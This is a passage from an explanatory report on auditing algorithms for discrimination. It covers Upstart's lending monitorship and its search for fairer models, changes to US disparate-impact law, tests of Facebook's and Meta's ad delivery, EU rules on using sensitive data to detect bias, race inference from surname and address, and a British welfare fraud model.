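The test also left out applicants who failed every partner bank's basic requirements, such as a minimum credit score, because Upstart's model never assessed them. The monitor found that leaving them out barely changed the applicant pool's make-up in early 2021. It then measured approvals using the terms of one large partner bank, which allowed the highest maximum interest rate. A bank with a lower maximum would probably refuse more people and show a larger gap in approvals.

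An approval ratio below 0.90 prompted a search for alternative models if the gap was also statistically significant. This threshold is stricter than the four-fifths rule used in hiring. The monitor argued that a lender can change an automated model and measure the effect more easily than an employer can redesign a hiring test. Only the ratio for black applicants fell below 0.90, in early 2021 and again in later data. The public reports withhold the ratio as confidential.

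### How the monitor searched for alternatives

The monitor tried many subsets of Upstart's existing features. For each one, it adjusted the settings that control how the model learns, retrained the model, and measured its accuracy and disparities. The search could remove features but not add any, and it kept Upstart's type of model. This search could have found the second and third models in the invented table, but not the last two.

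A promising alternative also had to pass the lender's ordinary checks on model quality. It could not create a significant new disparity for another tested group, significantly worsen an existing one, or predict much less accurately for another group. These conditions are reasonable, but they mean that harm to any one tested group can disqualify an alternative. Relman Colfax gives the example of an alternative that raises black applicants' ratio from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers women's from 0.99 to 0.98. If every statistically significant decline counted, this alternative could be rejected for the small change in women's ratio, despite the large gain for black applicants. The 0.90 threshold prevents this because women's ratio stays well above it.

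Most candidates lost too much accuracy or did not improve the approval ratios enough. The monitor concentrated on two, numbered Model 2 and Model 4:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in number of loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
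| Change in their expected annual return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

The 4.8 points are in Upstart's own error measure, which combines the risk of default with the risk that a borrower repays early and so pays less interest. The average error is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large 4.8 points is relative to it.

Both models improved the ratios for black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 brought every tested group to at least 0.90. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, which performed as well as Upstart's model at every level of risk when judged only on predicting default. Model 4 was less likely to mistake good borrowers for defaulters but missed more actual defaulters, so some of the additional borrowers might have taken on debts they could not repay.

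The profit figures probably exaggerate the cost of switching, because they assume that the predictions of Upstart's current model are exactly right. When an alternative model disagrees about a loan, the disagreement therefore tends to lower its estimated profit. The monitor knew the assumption was false, since Upstart's model had predicted too many defaults on past loans. Model 2 and Model 4 also predicted too many, although Model 4's error was the smallest.

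The estimates also could not include refused applicants who would have repaid, because Upstart had repayment records only for people whose loans it had approved. An auditor of redlining faces the same difficulty. If an earlier model wrongly refused a group of good borrowers, recognising them would not improve the estimated performance of either the current model or an alternative trained on those records.

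### The disagreement over accuracy

Upstart had updated its model by the time the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended applying its method to future versions instead of asking the company to adopt Model 2. Upstart accepted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but not the rule for how much accuracy an alternative could lose.

The monitor based its rule on how much a model's measured error varies with the data. Upstart divided its records into subsets and tested the model on each one after training it on the others. From five such tests, the monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points for the average error. It accepted an alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points above that of Upstart's model, reasoning that Upstart had already accepted this much uncertainty by using its own model. Model 2 was within the limit, but Model 4 was not.

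Upstart instead measured the difference between the two models' errors on each subset. Suppose, for example, that the current model's errors on five subsets are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points, and an alternative's error is exactly 5 points higher on each. The current model averages 500, with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative, which averages 505, passes the monitor's rule. Under Upstart's method, all five differences are 5 points, so the alternative is clearly less accurate.

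Upstart's method is the better test of whether an alternative is less accurate. But as the monitor argued, a difference can be certain and still too small to matter to a business. The weakness of the monitor's rule is that its limit depends on the amount of testing. With 15 tests instead of five, the limit would have been about 5 points, which the monitor thought too narrow, and Model 2 would only just have passed. With enough data the limit would shrink towards zero, even though losing 5 points of accuracy would cost the lender as much as before.

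A limit based on the lender's other decisions would be easier to defend. Some lenders tolerate a 5% fall in a standard accuracy measure before they rebuild a model, and use the same figure when they consider alternative models. Upstart typically required an improvement of at least 1 point to justify the expense of updating its model. That suggests it could tolerate a 1-point loss for the sake of fairness, but it doesn't justify a loss of 4.8 points.

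The monitor also tested whether small differences last. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans from before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of five subsets. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the monitor tested only one later quarter and had used later data to decide which features to remove, which may have helped the alternative.

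The parties were still at an impasse when the monitorship ended in March 2024. Relman Colfax warned that alternatives usually score slightly worse, because developers have already tuned the existing model for the chosen measure. A lender that insists on equal accuracy will therefore rarely adopt an alternative, and even an elaborate search could become "window-dressing". Upstart said its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

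### Lenders' objections

Upstart argued that its business depends on predicting as accurately as possible. Banks and investors fund its loans and could take their money elsewhere if the loans perform worse than expected. Under both alternative models, Upstart would have earned more in fees because more applicants would have accepted loans, while its partners would have borne most of any losses. This partly supports Upstart's claim that accuracy matters more to it than to an ordinary bank, although its partners' losses may have been smaller than estimated.

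Upstart developed a new technique for reducing disparate impact, in which a second model detects disparities and feeds them back to the first during training. Citing operational costs, Upstart planned to use it only when a group's approval ratio fell below 0.80. For ratios between 0.80 and 0.90, it would generally use a more traditional search. The monitor recommended using the new technique, if it worked, for every ratio below 0.90.

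An alternative model may also look fair only on the records used to find it, as in Black, Gillis and Hall's mortgage experiment. Searching thousands of models increases this risk, so a lender needs to confirm the chosen model's fairness on records not used in the search.

Upstart told National Mortgage News that lower approval rates for black applicants were an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores. That may explain much of the gap, but it doesn't show whether the lender could reduce the gap without losing much accuracy, which is the question at step three.

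The most difficult objection is that this process uses race to choose a model. None of the monitor's alternatives used race as a feature, but the monitor needed estimates of race to compare them. An applicant refused by the new model could argue that the lender chose it for racial reasons. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing the results by race. The Court also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to make it fair to everyone. Comparing models before deployment seems closer to designing a test than to discarding its results, but the case concerned employment and does not settle the question for lenders.

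### A duty to search, and what a failed search proves

In court, the plaintiff has to identify the alternative at step three. Few rejected applicants have the lender's data, its model or the means to train thousands of other models. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) says this made it hard for plaintiffs to find alternatives, and that the law neglected the subject for decades. It argues that multiplicity changes this, because a less discriminatory alternative exists in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact. It concludes that businesses should make reasonable efforts to find one.

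The case for putting this burden on lenders is strong, since they already compare many models when they build one. The claim about "nearly all cases" is harder to accept without specifying τ. In the monitor's experience, fairer models commonly lose some accuracy, so the claim is more plausible if the law tolerates small losses than if it demands exactly equal accuracy.

A lender can almost never prove that no better model exists, although it can prove that one does by producing it. With 50 features, there are more than a quadrillion subsets to choose from, even before the lender changes the type of model or any settings. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* describes other research from 2025 that makes a similar point about the size of the search. That research proposes limits on the time and resources a lender must spend, and rules for what the search should optimise.

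The mathematical tradeoff between accuracy and equal approval rates rules out very few alternative models. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are black and 80 of them would repay, compared with 810 of the other 900. A perfect model would approve 80% of black applicants and 90% of the rest. Approving ten more black applicants would equalise the rates but misclassify those ten, or 1% of all applicants. A lender whose model is wrong 14% of the time therefore can't use this calculation to show that no fairer model would be as accurate. To show that, it would need to know the error rate of the best possible predictor, which is usually unknown.

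A duty to search for fairer models can therefore require a reasonable effort, but not proof that none exists. To judge the effort, an auditor needs a record of the features and model types the lender tried, the loss of accuracy it would accept, and the results for the models it rejected. Setting the limit on accuracy loss before the search would stop the lender from choosing one just low enough to exclude the fairest model.

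### US law in December 2026

For decades Regulation B included an "effects test", its term for disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) traces the wording to 1977. In April 2023 a senior CFPB official said that rigorous searches for less discriminatory alternatives are a critical part of complying with fair-lending law.

The federal government has since reversed its position. On 23 April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and rules that include disparate-impact liability, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). That November, the CFPB (2025) proposed to change Regulation B. The proposal received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2026), but the agency adopted the rule as proposed on 22 April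 2026. The new rule removes the effects test and states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the agency's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*.

The rule took effect on 21 July. Four organisations had already sued, including the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) and BLDS, a consultancy that had worked on the Upstart monitorship. They argue that the agency can't abolish disparate-impact claims because the statute allows them. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The case will probably reach the Supreme Court, according to the same article, and the Court may well side with the agency. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration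 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

Other laws still provide for disparate-impact claims:

| Law | What it covers | Basis for disparate-impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA | All types of credit | Removed from Regulation B; courts have yet to decide the challenges to the new rule |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing, including home loans | The Supreme Court recognised these claims in 2015 |
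| Title VII | Employment | Congress wrote the test into the statute |
| State law | Varies by state | California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York still recognise these claims, according to Leung (2026) |

An executive order can't repeal a statute or stop private lawsuits. Under the federal housing department's 2013 rule, the test was whether another practice "could" serve the defendant's interests with less discriminatory effect, and the department deliberately left out the words "equally effective". The department can change its rules and enforcement priorities, but disparate-impact claims in housing rest on the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act.

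A mortgage lender therefore still has a strong legal reason to look for alternatives. A company that handles unsecured personal loans has a much weaker reason, which depends mainly on state law and the outcome of the two lawsuits. It also has fewer ways to help disadvantaged groups directly. During the monitorship, Upstart proposed a special credit programme offering certain groups lower rates, but the monitor and the advocacy groups declined to endorse it. The new rule bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for such a programme.

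Disparate treatment remains illegal everywhere under federal law, so a lender still cannot legally reject an equally accurate model *because* it approves more black applicants. But a plaintiff would need evidence of that motive, most likely from the lender's development records, and a lender with no duty to search for alternative models can avoid creating those records.

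## Missing group data: Facebook's advertising tools and Europe's rule on sensitive data

Almost every test in the earlier cases depends on knowing who belongs to which group. If a company doesn't hold that information, nobody can use its records to show a disparity. The information can be missing for well-meant reasons. In 2019 Facebook stopped one of its advertising tools from using age, gender and several other traits to prevent discrimination, but the tool's audiences stayed almost as skewed as before. In Europe, data protection law has stopped many companies from recording ethnicity or health, even to check their models for bias. The EU relaxed that rule in July 2026.

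### The Special Ad Audiences experiment

In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents stop protected groups from seeing housing ads. The settlement a year later changed a tool called Lookalike Audiences. An advertiser gives this tool a list of people, such as its customers, and Facebook finds other users who resemble them. For housing, credit and job ads, Facebook introduced a version called Special Ad Audiences. It worked the same way but did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, the gender a user is interested in, or postal code.

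In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues tested whether this made the audiences more balanced. They drew lists of 10,000 people from New York's voter records, each with a different share of men, and gave every list to both tools. They then showed the same ad for Google's search engine to each resulting audience and used Facebook's reports to see who received it.

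Facebook doesn't report race, so the researchers used voter records from North Carolina, where voters state their race. Facebook's planning tool estimates how many people an ad can reach in a given audience. The researchers measured how far that estimate fell when they excluded a list of 900,000 white voters, which showed how many of those voters were in the audience. They then did the same with a list of 900,000 black voters.

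| Source list | What the researchers measured | Lookalike audience | Special Ad audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | Women among those shown the ad | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Men only | Men among those shown the ad | Over 99% | Over 95% |
| Black voters only | Share of the black list included | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| Black voters only | Share of the white list included | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| White voters only | Share of the black list included | 16.9% | 10.4% |
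| White voters only | Share of the white list included | 42.0% | 35.8% |

Removing gender barely reduced the skew. For race, the Special Ad audience built from black voters included black voters at five times the rate of white voters, compared with just under four times for the Lookalike audience. When the researchers repeated the race test with 20 new lists for each race, Special Ad audiences were still skewed, though slightly less than Lookalike ones. The race results are less certain than the gender results because most people in the audiences were not on the North Carolina lists, so their race is unknown.

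The researchers also acted as an employer, in this case Facebook, looking for people similar to its current staff. They uploaded about 12 million possible email addresses ending in @fb.com, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. Of the people shown a job ad aimed at the resulting Special Ad audience, 88% were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of recipients in the first case and 15% in the second.

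Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. The tool could find people of the same gender or age without those fields because Facebook had so much other data about its users, much as a lender's model can infer age from pension income. The researchers could measure the racial skew only because a US state publishes its voters' race.

### Meta's next system and its racial categories

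In June 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled a federal lawsuit over discrimination in its housing ads. According to the US Department of Justice's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and built a replacement called the Variance Reduction System. The new system compares the people who see an ad with those who were eligible to see it, and changes the advertiser's bids to bring the two groups closer in makeup. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it had to estimate it for this comparison.

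Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain the calculation. For each ad,

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the ad's views|,

where Meta weights the eligible audience by how many ads of any kind each person has recently seen. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men get 40% of the views, the variance is 10%. For ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement requires a variance by race of no more than 10% in 81% of housing ads, and no more than 5% in 61% of them.

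The racial groups in Meta's G are African American, Hispanic, white and "other", so Asian and Native American users are combined in "other". Suppose the eligible audience is 6% Asian and 4% Native American. If Asian users get 10% of the views and Native Americans get none, "other" has its expected share and adds nothing to the variance. An ad can also meet the limit while excluding a group that Meta does count. If black users are 8% of the eligible audience and never see the ad, the variance is 8%, so the ad passes the 10% test, though not the 5% one. Meta calculates the variance for race and gender separately, so it doesn't measure black women as a group.

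Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical ads with and without the system. The system reduced the variance, but the ads reached fewer people for the same money. The researchers also point out that the settlement counts views, so Meta could lower the variance by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few people. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checks Meta's compliance from totals that Meta supplies, so it can confirm the arithmetic but has little means of checking the breakdown by group.

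Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. The court was due to oversee it until 27 June 2026, according to the US Department of Justice. *Into the Unknown* (May 2026) describes the system as still in use.

### Why European law restricts group data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes one rationale for this: an organisation can't discriminate on a trait it never learns about. The Special Ad Audiences experiment shows the limit of this reasoning. Hiding an applicant's religion stops a recruiter from rejecting her on sight of it, but doesn't stop a model that can pick up the same trait from hundreds of other facts.

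As van Bekkum (2025) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, the ban covers four of the six traits protected by EU discrimination directives: disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. The other two, age and gender, are not special categories, so the ban doesn't stop a company from testing its model for bias against older people or women.

People can consent to the use of their sensitive data, but organisations often can't get valid consent. A job applicant, for instance, may feel she has no real choice. Van Bekkum found no national law in Europe that filled the gap. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told a Dutch dating app, Breeze, that it could and must adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. According to van Bekkum, no legal exception let the company use the data it needed to do so.

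### Article 10(5) and the 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, created an exception in 2024. Article 10 requires providers (roughly, those who develop a system and put it on the market) to examine the datasets of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or essential services, for bias. Article 10(5) allowed them to process sensitive data where "strictly necessary" for this purpose. The exception did not cover deployers, the organisations that use a system, or systems outside the high-risk list, such as dating apps. Van Bekkum reads it as covering only bias in the datasets used for development, not bias that appears when someone uses a system in a new setting.

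The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, deleted Article 10(5) and replaced it with a broader Article 4a. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deployers of high-risk systems may now use the exception too, as may providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Six conditions carry over from the old article:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
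2. Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
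6. Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

For the newly included organisations, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A dating app could now qualify. Under the amendment, however, this extension creates no obligation to look for bias, so the app's owner could test for bias by ethnicity but not disability, or by neither. The owner would have to record why it used sensitive data, but not why it left a group untested.

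Providers of high-risk systems will have to test them, but the Omnibus postponed this duty to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. In the meantime, providers may use the exception to prepare.

### The privacy objection

*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, calls Article 4a a "worrying derogation". The organisations fear that it will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. They also doubt that pseudonymisation gives enough protection, because AI tools can now often identify the people in a coded dataset. Most of the AI Act's other requirements don't apply to systems outside the high-risk list, so regulators will find it harder to notice misuse there. The EU's data protection authorities, EDPB and EDPS (2026), accepted the extension in principle but wanted to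 limit it to cases where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious".

The opposing argument is that nobody can show a disparity without group data. Van Bekkum illustrates this with a government agency that looks for fraud among students who claim the higher grant for living away from home. Its model uses a student's age, type of education and distance from their parents' address. Any of these could be closely related to ethnicity, and the only way to find out is to compare them with the students' actual ethnicity. The example comes from an audit of the Dutch student finance agency, in which the auditors lacked sensitive data, so they tested for bias against groups that discrimination law doesn't protect.

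Both sides have valid concerns, and the conditions in Article 4a are meant to address them. But some of these safeguards make independent scrutiny harder. If no other party may see the data, an outside auditor may have to rely on the company's own figures, as Guidehouse does with Meta's. If the company deletes the data after correcting the bias, nobody can later repeat the test on the same people. Giving a regulator the right to inspect the data before deletion would reduce this problem without letting the data circulate widely.

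### Inferring race from a name and an address

Meta estimates race by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, as Upstart did for its monitor. It begins with the racial make-up of people with a given surname, then adjusts this according to where the person lives. With only two groups, the formula is

P(black) = s_b × a_b ÷ (s_b × a_b + s_w × a_w),

where s_b and s_w are the shares of people with that surname who are black and white, and a_b and a_w are the shares of all black and all white residents who live in that postal code.

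Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are black and 60% are white, and that a postal code is home to 6 in every 1,000 black people and 1 in every 1,000 white people. For someone with that surname who lives there, multiplying the figures for each race gives 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white. The estimated probability that the person is black is 2.4 ÷ (2.4 + 0.6) = 80%. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each race, and that the company's customers resemble the general population. The auditors in the Dutch case could not use public figures on ethnicity by postal code, because students with grants probably differ from their neighbours.

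Even if every probability is right, the measured gap can be wrong. Take two neighbourhoods of 1,000 people. One is 80% black and 20% white, and the other is the reverse. An analyst who knows only addresses can either count each person partly in both groups, as the Upstart monitor did, or assign everyone to the likelier race. These are the gaps in approval rates between white and black applicants under two lenders:

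| How the lender decides | True gap | Gap when each person counts partly in both groups | Gap when everyone gets the likelier race |
|---|---|---|---|
| By neighbourhood: approves 20% in the first, 60% in the second | 24 points | 24 points | 40 points |
| By race: approves 20% of black and 60% of white applicants | 40 points | 14 points | 24 points |

Partial counting measures redlining correctly but misses most of the gap when the lender discriminates directly by race. Assigning everyone to one race exaggerates the effect of redlining and still understates direct discrimination. An analyst can't tell from the estimates alone which situation applies. Imana and colleagues leave open how these estimates affect Meta's system.

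### Guarantees for proxy groups

A proxy group is defined by an available stand-in, such as an estimate of race, instead of the trait itself. In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) proved that tests on proxy groups can set an upper limit on how badly a model performs for the true groups. In their experiments, correcting a model for the proxy groups also significantly reduced the errors for the true groups. Multiaccuracy is a weaker standard than multicalibration and requires only that the average score in each group match the group's actual rate.

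A simple version of such a limit is easy to derive. Suppose a model's scores are right on average for everyone the proxy places in a group, but the proxy misplaces 5% of the population. Only the misplaced people can hide an error, and no score can be off by more than 100 points. The model's average error on the true group is therefore at most

share of the population misplaced ÷ group's share of the population.

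For a group that makes up half the population, the limit is 5% ÷ 50%, or 10 points. For a group that makes up a tenth, it is 50 points, which is too loose to guarantee much. Information about the model's overall accuracy can tighten the limit, but small groups still get the weakest protection. Someone also has to know how often the proxy is wrong, and Van Bekkum notes that methods presented as avoiding sensitive data probably still need some of it to check their proxies.

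A company that chooses a proxy is choosing G again. If the proxy is surname and address, the "black" group consists mainly of people whose names and neighbourhoods are typical of black residents. A black family with a common English surname in a mostly white suburb counts largely as white, so the test gives little weight to how the model treats them. Surnames and postal codes are also almost no help in identifying disability or sexual orientation, so a company that relies on them will leave those groups out. An auditor should ask why the company chose its proxy, how often it is wrong for each group, and whether another proxy would change the result.

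### Trusted third parties and surveys

An independent body could also hold the group data. The company would send it a coded list of people and decisions. The body would match the codes to its own records and send back only the approval rate for each group, so the company would never learn anyone's ethnicity. But people missing from the body's records would drop out of the result, just as most members of the Facebook audiences were missing from the North Carolina lists. In the EU, the fourth condition in Article 4a seems to stop a company from handing over ethnicity data it has collected itself. A body that already holds such data would need its own legal basis for using it this way.

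A company can also ask people which groups they belong to. A survey lets people describe themselves and avoids the errors that come from inferring their group, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. If the people a model treats worst are the least willing to answer, the survey will understate the disparity.

### A British welfare model tested on one protected trait

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a fraud model to check requests for advances, which are early payments to people who claim the benefit Universal Credit. Staff then review the requests it flags. British equality law protects nine characteristics, but the fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers only age, officially because survey answers are missing.

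The department knew everyone's age from their date of birth, but it asks claimants about other traits in optional questions. It uses the answers only if at least 70% of people give one. Too few of the people flagged by the model did so, after the department excluded "prefer not to say". The 70% rule guards against misleading results, but it also means that a trait can go untested because claimants are reluctant to answer. The department could have published a range of possible results, as Gerchick and colleagues did for hiring audits with missing data.

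Age was the one protected trait it tested, and the results showed a problem. Compared with claimants aged 35 to 44, those aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged, but a flag was only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. If the model flagged 20 of every 1,000 requests from the younger group and half of those flags were correct, 10 legitimate claimants would face a check. In the older group, it would flag 56 of every 1,000 and about 16 of those flags would be correct, so about 40 legitimate claimants would face a check. The department promised to retrain the model but saw "minimal concerns of discrimination", partly because a person makes every final decision. The typical delay for a legitimate claimant was one day.

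The department's choice of labels also affected how many protected traits it seemed to have tested. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 found significant disparities for age, disability, marital status and nationality, all of which it called protected characteristics. In the 2025 assessment, the department instead reports on "reported illness", couples' claims and nationality, and states that none of these can stand in for a protected trait. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the department uses the same kinds of data as proxies for disability, marital status and ethnicity. The newer labels are more accurate, since not every illness is a disability and not every couple is married. But they turn a finding about disabled people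 into one about a group the law doesn't protect. Keeping the proxy and reporting its likely error would have been more informative.

Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* Amnesty also signed EDRi's paper against Article 4a. The two positions are compatible if Amnesty wants to let a public body test its own fraud model under close supervision without giving every AI company the same permission, but they show how hard it is to demand both privacy and evidence about whether a system discriminates.

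In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reported on its discussions with the department. It said it was assured, on the basis of classified information, that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model (IMA 2026). That assurance covers the model's inputs but not its results. The department's own figures for 2024–25 show that the model flagged foreign nationals 2.27 times as often as British ones, although its flags were about equally likely to be correct for both groups.
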